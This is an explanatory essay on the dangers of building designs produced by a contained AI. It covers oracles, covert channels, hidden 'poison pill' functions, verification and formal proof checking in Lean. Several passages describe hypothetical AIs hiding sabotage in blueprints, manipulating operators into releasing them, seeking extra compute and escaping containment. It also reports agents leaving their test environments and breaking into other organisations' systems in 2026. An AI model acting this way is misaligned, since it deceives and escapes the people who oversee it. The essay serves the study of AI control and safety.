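# Risks of acting on designs from a contained AI: biology, nanotechnology and code

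## What is a contained AI, and how can its designs affect the world outside?

A contained AI, or boxed AI, is one that people keep from acting on the outside world except through outputs they approve. In the usual picture, it has no internet connection or control over other machines, and people type questions and read its answers. The idea appeals mostly to researchers who expect AI to become much more capable than its makers, because it seems to let them use such a system's answers without having to trust it with anything.

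A contained AI can affect the outside world when people follow its instructions. For example, it cannot build a water pump, but it can describe one that a town then builds. A design, or blueprint, is an output that tells people or machines how to make something. The thing they make is the artefact, which might be a molecule, an organism, a device or a running program. Since the early 2010s, writers on AI safety have warned that an AI's designs can cause harm outside its box even if the box is perfectly sealed.

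### Containment and the oracle

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets two goals for containing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Containment should stop the AI from tampering with its surroundings without permission, and it should keep researchers' observations of the AI trustworthy. If the AI can rewrite its own log files, researchers will learn very little from their tests, even if nothing can escape containment.

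They require no unintended inputs or outputs, logs that the AI cannot alter, automatic checks that shut it down when it misbehaves, test runs that researchers can repeat exactly, a reset that leaves nothing behind, and no contact between one experiment and another. Disconnecting the AI from the network meets only some of these requirements. In 2016 no available software met them all, though Babcock and colleagues thought that layers of existing techniques, with a few new components, could.

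Containment makes an AI less useful, and they sort containment measures by how much usefulness is lost. A light measure is about as much trouble as adopting a software library. A medium one noticeably slows the AI or its development, and a heavy one severely hinders either. Restricting an AI to a handful of multiple-choice answers counts as heavy. It would make it very hard for the AI to persuade its operators of anything, but it would also prevent the AI from giving them a design, such as one for a pump.

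An oracle is a contained AI whose only permitted action is answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Part of the reason is that an oracle has to receive questions and give answers to be useful, so, as LessWrong's *Oracle AI* points out, it is not causally isolated from the world.

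People disagree about whether an oracle would have aims of its own. A pocket calculator answers questions without having any. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that a very capable oracle could not work that way, because it would have to decide what to learn and which lines of thought to pursue, and deciding such things well takes something like goals. This seems right, but it shows only that answering hard questions takes purposeful search. The oracle's goals might not extend beyond finding the answer. Whether they do depends on how people build and train the system.

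### Authorised and covert channels

The theory of confining programs is older than the worry about AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and fears that it will pass the data to the program's owner. He asked how to confine the program so that it could send information only to the customer.

Lampson sorted the leaks he found by the route they took. Some used storage, such as a file that the owner could read later. Others used what he called legitimate channels, which exist to carry information. For instance, the owner has to receive a copy of the bill, and a program could encode a message in the amount. The rest used covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For example, a program affects how busy the computer is, and someone else on the same machine can observe that.

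Lampson's remedy for both legitimate and covert channels was "masking", which means the customer determines everything the program puts into them. If the owner publishes a price list, the customer can work out the bill in advance, so the program can't hide a message in it. For covert channels, Lampson also allowed the less demanding option of accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, applies the scheme to AI and gives a text terminal as an example of a legitimate channel. ("Authorised channel" means the same thing and is less likely to suggest that whatever travels along it is harmless.) In Lampson's case, the answer sent back to the customer was what the customer had paid for, so it didn't count as a leak. With a contained AI, the people who receive the answer are among those who need protection, and the answer itself may harm them. Masking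 doesn't help either, because the town would have to specify every line of the pump drawing in advance, and if it could do that, it would have no reason to ask for the drawing.

A design leaves the box by the authorised channel. Someone asks for it, the AI produces it, and an operator reads it and passes it to the engineers. This would happen even if the box were perfect and every covert channel were closed, because the operators built the box to get designs out of it. Stronger containment makes it harder for the AI to escape, but it doesn't make the designs any safer.

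Lampson noticed this side of the problem but set it aside. He wrote that, besides leaking data, a confined program can injure its customer because "it may not perform as advertised", and he saw no general technical solution to that short of certifying the program. He took some comfort from the fact that a customer who gets bad results at least has the evidence and can claim compensation, whereas a leak usually leaves no trace. This offers little reassurance for AI designs. A customer can show that a pump delivers half the promised water, but has no such evidence if the pump delivers all the water and also does something else, because the results the customer knows to check are correct. Compensation also helps only if someone can repair or pay for the damage.

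Stuart Armstrong put the point more starkly in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), a companion to the paper with Sandberg and Bostrom. He warns that an oracle much cleverer than humans could offer them "brilliant technology with undetectable 'poison pills'". He concludes that nobody should consider such an AI safe merely because it is in a box. The warning depends mostly on the poison pills being undetectable, but the passage gives no argument that they would be.

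Armstrong nevertheless recommends boxing, for two fairly sound reasons. A good physical box rules out a whole class of escapes, especially those that depend on access to a factory. People with very different politics could also agree on boxing. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give an autonomous AI different values, but they would all want an oracle to stay in the box and answer accurately. This second argument is stronger for facts than for designs, because an oracle that answers everyone accurately will also give accurate blueprints to people who want to build very different things.

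### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the oracle with two alternatives, the genie and the sovereign. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes a genie as carrying out a high-level command and then waiting for another, and a sovereign as acting on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. Asked how to supply a town with water, an oracle might return drawings for a pump, while a genie would build and install the pump, then stop. A sovereign would have a standing aim, perhaps to keep the town supplied, and would decide for itself whether to build a pump, a pipeline or a dam.

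A genie needs access to workshops, materials and money to carry out a command, and its owners have to guard each of these. Bostrom argues that people who intend to confine a genie that tightly may do better to withhold the access and ask for blueprints instead of actions. This gives them time to examine a design before anyone acts on it. If the design is for a pump, engineers can read the drawings, show them to a colleague, build one pump in a field and watch it for a year, or decide not to build it.

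The pause takes time and skilled labour. According to the guide, oversight becomes very slow if people have to understand every decision, and closely supervised systems may not be able to compete with ones that run more freely. It is tempting to shorten the pause once the first few designs have worked. An oracle whose owners build every blueprint as soon as it arrives is not very different from a genie that acts through people. Bostrom notes that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they could ultimately do, and how they rank in safety is less obvious than it looks.

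A genie could also describe what it is about to do and wait for approval. The guide gives reasons to doubt that this preview would catch many problems. A large action has complicated consequences and the description has to be short, so the genie must choose which details to include. If it has misunderstood what people care about, it will not know which details would alarm them. Blueprints share some of this weakness, because someone could study a complete set of drawings for the pump without learning what it will do to the river.

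### Hidden function, honest error and misuse

Suppose the town has built the pump, and it moves more water than the old one for the same electricity. This could still turn out badly in at least three quite different ways.

The pump might have a hidden function, an effect that its designer intended but its users did not know about. For example, the AI might have chosen parts that wear out together after five years, so that the town would have to come back with more questions. The pump would look normal in daily use. An AI would design in a hidden function only if it had aims beyond the question and was capable enough to serve them through a pump, so the dispute about whether oracles have goals matters here.

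Harm from an honest error doesn't require any such assumption. The pump could work as intended but draw groundwater faster than rain replaces it, drying up the wells on neighbouring farms, without the AI or the engineers having foreseen it. Human engineers often make mistakes of this sort. A more capable designer may make fewer of them, but people may also build its designs faster and in larger numbers.

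Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with a design that works as described. For example, a landowner upstream could get hold of the drawings, build ten pumps and take the river's water before it reaches anybody else. Bostrom's chapter also notes that someone might misuse an oracle even if it works as intended. This can happen whether or not the AI has bad aims, or any aims at all.

Distinguishing these harms is useful because the safeguards against them differ. Verification means establishing that a design does what its designer claims and nothing harmful beyond that.

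| Safeguard | Hidden function | Honest error | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing covert channels | No help once the design is out | No help | Stops only leaks to outsiders |
| Giving the AI better aims | Goes to the root of it | Little help | Some help, if the AI refuses harmful requests |
| Comparing designs from several separate AIs | Helps if the AIs cannot coordinate | Helps where they make different mistakes | No help |
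| Verification, including trials | Helps if the checks reach the hidden effect | Often the best protection | No help |
| Controlling who receives the design | Limits how many people build it | Limits how many people build it | The main protection |

The row on comparison follows a suggestion by Armstrong. Operators ask several somewhat different oracles the same question, and the oracles cannot communicate, so a lie succeeds only if all of them tell the same one. This is easier to apply to a yes-or-no question than to the design of a pump, because two honest oracles may well design different pumps.

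Armstrong also proposes spot checks. The operators ask only questions that they could solve themselves, given enough time. After the AI has answered, they choose a random selection of the answers and test them thoroughly. If they test a thousand and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all the answers are bad, provided that their tests can detect a bad answer. That is quite reassuring about accidental errors in pump designs, but much less so about hidden functions. An AI with an aim of its own might need only one bad design among thousands, and the test result doesn't rule that out. Asking only questions that people could solve themselves also excludes many of the designs that would make such an AI worth consulting.

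Preventing misuse conflicts with reducing the other two risks. Verification works better when many independent experts can examine the drawings, but each of them could pass the drawings to the landowner upstream. This tradeoff is easy for a water pump, where the town should probably publish the drawings, but much harder for some designs in biology.

### How contained are the models of 2026?

Most models the public uses are not contained in any of the senses above. They work as agents that can browse the web, run code and act through their users' accounts. In Bostrom's terms, they are closer to genies than to oracles, because they carry out a task and then wait for the next one.

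The laboratories have not released their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some of these models' output still reaches the outside world. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's AI, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results.

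In these cases the model stays inside and its result is released, much as with an oracle. But proofs are among the easiest results to release this way, because people can check a proof without building anything, and a small trusted program can check every step of a formal proof.

An unreleased model is not necessarily contained, because a company can keep it from customers and still give it tools, code and network access on its own premises. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. Mills's sources described the newest models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke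 into other organisations' systems during the summer of 2026, and that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations.

Those are failures of containment, and better engineering might fix them. People inside and outside the companies are now debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use only. Some favour letting outsiders benefit through products in fields such as science and mathematics. If the laboratories do this, most people will encounter the strongest AI systems only through their output, which will include designs that somebody wants to build.

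## What is the argument that acting on such designs is dangerous?

People who build what a very capable AI has designed may be carrying out its plans as well as their own, and may not realize this until it is too late to stop. Versions of this argument have been published since at least 1993, well before any AI could design much. They differ in who builds the designs and how much the builders know, which affects how much containing the AI would protect people.

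### From "helpful advice" to alien blueprints

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) replies to Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, asked readers to imagine living under house arrest, with masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One day for the masters would feel like more than 2,700 years to the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom, but he gave no example. The prisoner would also need more than time to think, because the advice has to work in a world that the prisoner can hardly see.

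In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of a fast-thinking AI that designs molecules, which people make to order without knowing what they are for. The products give the AI its first physical tools, and after perhaps a week it no longer needs human help.

Yudkowsky admitted that this was only a route he had thought of, and he expected a cleverer mind to find a better one. That makes his claim hard to refute, since ruling out one route leaves all the others. It also makes the story weak evidence that any route exists. He assumed the worst because, he argued, an AI that would hurt people if it had magic has something wrong with it, whether or not it ever gets magic. This is a sensible way to look for faults in an AI's aims, but it doesn't help a town decide whether to build a pump that an AI designed.

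The AI in his story isn't contained either. It can contact anyone, and the people who help it think they are doing an ordinary job. The operators of an oracle would know that a design came from a machine they had reason to distrust, and they could decide not to use it.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns about brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills", given to people who asked for it and know it came from an oracle. It also warns that an oracle might become so important to the economy or to society that people dare not turn it off, whatever it does. The oracle could become that important without hiding anything, as long as its designs were good.

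Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, consider a message from space that contains an alien AI. Cautious officials run it on an isolated computer on the moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer, which might consist of blueprints for nanobots (microscopic machines). Hippke and Learned ask whether people should build the nanobots and release them into the world without understanding how they work.

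Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, outlines the book's main scenario, in which a superintelligent AI looks for ways to gain power, then designs and releases a virus that spreads easily and seems mild. This AI acts for itself, but according to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first.

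The book's online supplement, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes closer to the case of a contained AI. MIRI's *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* describes an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. To produce the miraculous technology that everyone hopes for, she will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, so in effect the AI acts through her. MIRI concludes that confining an AI keeps it safe only as long as it also keeps the AI from being useful.

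Alice just does her job and never releases the AI, but readers often mistake the argument for a claim about persuasion. Yudkowsky made that claim separately, by playing a boxed AI in private chats and persuading some of his gatekeepers to release him (three out of five, by Armstrong's count).

The dilemma is too simple, because an AI's usefulness and its danger don't necessarily grow in proportion, even though both come through its outputs. A machine-checked proof, for example, can be very useful and gives Alice nothing to build. The danger depends on what she is making and how much of it she understands.

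### The premises

None of these writers sets the argument out as a list, but the version about poison pills depends on roughly five premises:

1. The AI has aims about the world outside the box.
2. It can foresee what an artefact made from its design will do there.
3. People cannot find the hidden function.
4. They build the artefact anyway.
5. Nobody can undo the harm.

Each of the five premises can be likely while the conclusion is much less likely. If each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 59 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is about 3 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates for a real case. The premises also aren't independent. A more capable AI can probably foresee more and hide more, so evidence for the premise about foresight is also some evidence that people will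 miss what the AI has hidden.

The list covers only hidden functions. Even if oracles have no aims, unintentional errors and misuse are still risks.

### Does the AI want anything outside the box?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals of their own, and that these goals will conflict with ours. Yudkowsky argued earlier, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, that even a question-answerer needs goals, but that argument only supports the claim that it would search purposefully, not that it would have plans for the world. Purposeful search could lead to such plans, because an AI trying to answer a hard question would usually do better with more computing power, which has to come from outside the box. The alien AI in Hippke and Learned's story asks for 10 per cent more computing capacity in return for its cure.

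Critics of the argument reply that some AIs would have no reason to plant a hidden function in a design. Suppose an AI cares only about the answer it is writing now, which is due on Friday. Extra computers that arrive next month won't improve that answer. A hidden function in a pump would take effect years later, if at all, and by then nothing matters to this AI.

This seems right, and Armstrong and O'Rourke give it a technical form in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). They expect most oracles to be motivated to gain control over the world by manipulating users through their answers. To remove this motive, they propose a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. An unread answer can't influence anyone, so the oracle gains nothing by slanting it.

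The idea suits predictions better than designs. Operators can hide a forecast of next year's rainfall in a safe and score it when the year is over. To score a pump design, somebody normally has to read it and build the pump. Operators could score it in a simulation instead, but then the oracle would look for designs that do well in the simulation, which a design could do by exploiting the simulation's mistakes.

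It is also hard to tell whether an AI cares only about its present answer. Such an AI would hand over harmless pump designs, but so would one with long-term aims that was waiting for a better opportunity. The objection from motive therefore supports trying to build such oracles, but it gives little reason to assume that any particular oracle cares only about its present answer.

### Drexler's narrow services

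More than 25 years after Vinge's reply, Drexler made a different proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that many AI services, each performing a bounded task, could provide the same range of abilities as one superhuman mind, so people don't have to build such a mind and then worry about its goals. Some of these services would develop new ones. He argues specifically that superintelligent systems could provide design and planning safely.

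Design is a hard test for this view, and Drexler accepts that an AI design system fits the usual description of a dangerous agent. But he argues that a large design job can be divided into smaller ones that don't need an agent. For the town's pump, one system might propose blade shapes, another calculate the flow, and another check the results for faults, while engineers choose among the options at each stage. Drexler sees this oversight as useful rather than as an obstacle, because it lets the engineers get the pump they want.

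Drexler mostly disputes the premise about aims. He argues that not all goals lead an AI to seek power or resources, and that systems with bounded goals can provide a comprehensive range of services. For example, controlling a town would do little to help a system that only calculates the flow through a pipe. Dividing the work among systems also makes it harder to hide a function in a design, because the systems that look for faults would have to cooperate with the one that planted it. Drexler thinks such collusion is fragile and easy for people to disrupt.

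He also considers what an AI should optimise when it gives advice. An AI that optimises for actual results has a reason to manipulate its clients' decisions, which it would not have if it optimised for the results each option would produce once chosen. Suppose one pump would deliver 100 litres a second, and the town is 50 per cent likely to build it after reading a frank description. A second pump would deliver only 80 litres a second, but its drawings are so attractive that the town is 90 per cent likely to build it. An AI that maximises the town's expected water supply will offer the second pump, since 0.9 × 80 is 72 and 0.5 × 100 is only 50. It will offer the first if it instead maximises the water a pump would deliver if built.

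Removing an AI's motive to manipulate people doesn't prevent honest errors. Neither AI takes the neighbours' wells into account, so the better pump may still dry them up.

Drexler concedes that AI services could empower bad actors and make it easier to develop dangerous agents, and that competition might still favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". He also leaves for further study the conditions under which a collection of services would avoid behaving like an agent. This is a large gap, because much of the proposal's safety depends on those conditions.

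The services model looks weaker as a forecast in 2026 than it did in 2019, because the leading models are general agents. The Argument attributes this to commercial demand, since companies want "AI employees" who can act independently. Even to answer a question in a browser window, an AI sometimes has to plan research, carry it out and deal with errors. Anyone who wants designs from an AI they don't trust can still use Drexler's approach, but they would have to choose it deliberately and probably accept some inconvenience.

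### Foresight and detection

To plant a hidden function, an AI has to know that the function will work. MIRI, like Vinge, relies heavily on speed of thought to argue that an AI could know this. MIRI's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* grants that an AI would need some time for physical tests and experiments, but suggests that this would probably not hinder a superintelligence much. MIRI expects such an AI to think at least 10,000 times faster than a human.

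The online essay *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* takes the opposite view. It argues that designers can't skip every experiment, because some of them test how the physical world works, and current knowledge is very unlikely to be enough to design a new kind of self-copying machine that works the first time. Its makers would need good laboratories, a series of prototypes, and detailed reports of how each one failed.

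This objection is stronger for a contained AI than for one with its own laboratory. To an AI thinking at 10,000 times human speed, a week-long experiment would seem to last about 190 years. The AI could plan the next experiment in that time, but it couldn't make the current one finish sooner. People also run the tests and decide what to report to the AI. If it needs three prototypes to get a pump right, it may well need prototypes to get the pump's hidden function right too, and the engineers would then be testing something they hadn't asked for. The argument that acting on the designs is dangerous is more convincing when the hidden effect depends only on science that is already well understood.

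An AI that can't reliably predict what its designs will do would find sabotage harder, but it would also be more likely to make honest mistakes. It couldn't rule out side effects, so its poor foresight is not a reason to build its designs quickly.

The premise that people can't find the hidden function is important to the argument but has surprisingly little support. Armstrong's warning assumes it, and MIRI supports it only with an analogy, comparing a superintelligence's invention to a machine built by an advanced alien race with a powerful incentive to trick its examiners. The analogy is fairly persuasive for machines that nobody understands, but it doesn't fit designs that are hard to think of and easy to follow once somebody has drawn them.

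Yudkowsky himself pointed out in 2008 that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, yet engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they deliberately use designs they can understand. Operators could apply the same rule to an AI's designs and refuse to build anything they can't follow, though they would lose the benefits of the designs they rejected. If such checks work, hidden functions are mainly a danger to people who skip them.

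### Why people might build it anyway

A design can do this harm only if someone builds it, so the argument also depends on people building designs they don't understand. Its supporters usually cite need or competition as reasons people would do so.

Hippke and Learned imagine an AI talking at night to a guard whose daughter is dying of cancer. The AI offers a cure in return for a small favour. They think nobody can ever rule out human error and emotion, even in a strict military experiment. News might also leak, and a majority of the public might come to favour releasing the AI. Hippke and Learned doubt that a democratic government should, or could, refuse at that point.

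Governments resist this kind of pressure in medicine. Most countries require trials of a new drug before its maker can sell it, even though some patients die waiting. They make exceptions for some desperate cases without abandoning the requirement. But a drug trial has an end date, while engineers who don't understand a nanobot may not know how long to test it.

An older argument concerns competition. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. He expected that laws against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. MIRI similarly argues that if one company constrained its AI so tightly that it could not act, an AI from a more reckless developer would gain control of the future. MIRI now calls the idea of boxing "quaint",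 because laboratories connect their AIs to the internet and let them run arbitrary code.

Competition explains well why developers stop containing their AIs, but it explains less about why they would act on an AI's designs. A company benefits almost at once from connecting its AI to the internet, but it benefits from building a device nobody understands only if the device works, and its customers, insurers and regulators may want to know why it works. Competition could still weaken these checks gradually. If nearly all of an AI's designs are fine, a firm that tests each one for a year will keep losing business to a firm that doesn't.

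People may also resist giving up an AI for reasons that have little to do with its safety. When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, so many users demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised. MIRI's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* cites this as a case where an AI won supporters through reflexive flattery, without trying to recruit anyone. This is far less serious than an economy that can't do without its oracle, but it makes the warning about such an economy somewhat more plausible.

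In *Constructor Theory* (2012), the physicist David Deutsch considers whether, for every possible task, some message from space would reliably get humanity to perform it. He guesses not, since people may not want to follow the instructions. He allows that a message might fool people into making something that destroyed them, but questions whether this could work very reliably, given human creativity.

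Someone who could send thousands of such messages wouldn't need reliability, because one success would be enough. But if a contained AI's operators discover one sabotaged design, they may never build another from it, so an AI with long-term aims would have to be fairly sure of success before it tried. Deutsch's point is therefore stronger against a contained AI than against a distant sender that loses nothing by failing.

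### Harm that nobody can undo

A sabotaged design is less dangerous if people can undo the harm. A town with a sabotaged pump, for example, could switch it off, compensate the neighbours and stop trusting the AI. The published scenarios are therefore about viruses and self-copying machines, which could keep spreading after their makers wanted them to stop. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, people can no longer respond once the AI has fast physical tools of its own, because events then happen at the AI's speed. That part of the story depends on a kind of nanotechnology that nobody has built.

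An AI might also have a practical reason not to do irreversible harm to people, since it needs them to run the power stations and chip factories. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems will no longer need any human work, physical or mental. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. If Lee is right, an AI with long-term aims would be foolish to destroy the people who keep it running. It might still want power over them, and it would gain some if, for example, a town came to depend on it for spare parts.

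### How small a risk is worth taking?

Hippke and Learned argue that if an AI has some chance of escape in every period, it will get out eventually. If that chance is a constant *p* each year, the chance of at least one escape in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 1 per cent after 10 years and 63 per cent after 1,000. The same formula gives the chance that people build at least one sabotaged design, if they build *n* designs and each has the same independent chance *p* of being sabotaged.

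But escape becomes certain only if people keep running the AI forever and the yearly chance doesn't shrink fast enough. They could use it for 10 years and then turn it off. If they improved their precautions so that the chance halved every year, starting from 0.1 per cent, the total would never exceed 0.2 per cent. The chance might rise instead, as the AI became more capable or its operators became less careful.

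Hippke and Learned still favour reading the message. They maintain that nobody can decontaminate a complex message with certainty, and that anyone strictly averse to risk would have to destroy it. But they judge the overall risk to be very small and the potential benefit very large, though they estimate neither, and they "strongly encourage" people to read it. Since they also expect a boxed AI to get out eventually, their optimism must rest largely on their view of the sender's aims. They suggest that a friendly sender may be much more likely than a malicious one.

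Their recommendation is also only to read the message. They never say whether anyone should build the nanobots.

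## Can people check a design they could not have made?

Sometimes people can easily check a design they could not have made. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people several minutes, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 works. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the search can take thousands of years of computer time, while the check still takes well under a second. The check also works on answers from a liar, however clever. Someone who offered 81 and 99 would fail because those numbers multiply to 8,019.

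If all designs were like this, people could safely use an AI they didn't trust, and the premise that nobody can find a hidden function would be false. The proportion of designs like this is one of the main disagreements between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on checking

Yudkowsky gave the pessimistic view in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect a very capable AI to kill everyone. He argues that people can't tell whether an AI's output will have good consequences by inspecting it, because those consequences depend on the real world, which people don't fully understand. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. Even with complete and honest drawings, they wouldn't know why the air comes out cold, because the machine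 relies on physics they hadn't discovered.

His argument is mostly about what he calls pivotal acts, roughly actions big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. If people can't already carry out such an act themselves, the AI's plan for it must rely on facts that the AI knows and they don't, so they can't work out all the plan's results from what they know. He concludes that if an output could save the world, people could not check it first.

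Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He shared much of the pessimism and agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. But he thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about checking, and clearly overconfident, because checking is much easier than making in almost every field of research and development. In the discussion that followed, he said, for example, that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it, and that testing a graphics chip is much easier than building one.

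Some readers objected that these examples mostly involve honest work, and that even honest work can fool people for a long time. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Others thought the hard part of judging work is often knowing what to ask. A town that has never run short of groundwater may not think to ask what a new pump will do to the wells. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth later guessed that his view of AI differed from Christiano's mainly over how easy it is to check work.

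Christiano replied that even someone who only wants people to think their hardware is useful usually ends up making useful hardware, because a convincing fake is harder to make. He also argued that most people can follow someone else's explanation of why a fake doesn't work. This seems right for designs that don't work, but a pump with a hidden function does work, so it would pass any test of whether it's a good pump.

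Christiano and Yudkowsky seem to have different checks in mind. Christiano's examples mostly show that people can tell whether something works, whereas Yudkowsky is worried about what else it does. With a flow meter, engineers can confirm in an afternoon that a pump delivers 100 litres a second. Confirming that it does nothing harmful is harder, because they have to search through everything it might do for as long as it runs.

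That search can fail even when nobody is hiding anything. Around 1930, chemists introduced CFCs as refrigerants because many of the older ones were poisonous or flammable. They tested the new gases for both hazards, and the gases passed. The engineers understood their refrigerators, but they had no reason to ask about the stratosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would destroy ozone there.

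Making a design can also be easier than checking one, because a designer can stick to methods they understand, while an examiner has to deal with whatever they are given. For instance, writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but telling whether someone else's program will ever stop can be very hard. Operators can remove much of this disadvantage by requiring the AI to supply, along with its answer, whatever would make the answer easy to check. This now works extremely well in mathematics.

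### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer generally does the checking because there are so many steps. Writing such proofs used to be extremely slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem.

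The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026 is longer still, at about 17 million lines. He wrote it with Claude in Lean, a language for formal proofs. There was no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The next day, before anyone could have read the proof, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct.

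They could do this because every proof in Lean has to pass a check by a small trusted program, the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes this arrangement and the extra checkers that Lean's developers recommend alongside the kernel. The kernel checks only that each step follows the rules, not whether the step is a good idea, so a longer proof adds steps to check without making the checking harder. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

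People still have to confirm what the proof proves. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any such proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He asked whether the formal statement means the same as the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement rather than another, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a fault in Lean's kernel.

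It was unusually easy to check that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis meant what it should. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published the statement more than a year earlier as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts had vetted it, and Claude could not substitute a more convenient one. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in the library.

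On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof that was about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that its theorem statements were identical to the originals, and six checkers accepted it after five hours. Since the statements hadn't changed, nobody had to reconsider what the proof showed.

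Understanding is taking much longer. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still rested on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove. The rule that people should accept only what they can follow is sensible for pumps, but it would have been too strict here, because a good enough checker can replace understanding.

### What can go wrong with a formal proof

The statement can be wrong. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is 3 or more, but the Lean version uses natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

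A Lean expert would spot that immediately, but other statements are much longer. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of the theorems it released in October 2026, but according to Xena, the code for around 38 of them doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that there was Lean code might assume so.

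The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, working with AI, published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. The disproof also got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of a second, unrelated bug, as Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). He pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

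He concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs and an up-to-date nanoda would have caught it. Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on such systems for decades, was less convinced. He wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. His complaint is fair, but there were very few such errors to catch until 2026, when AI became good at finding them.

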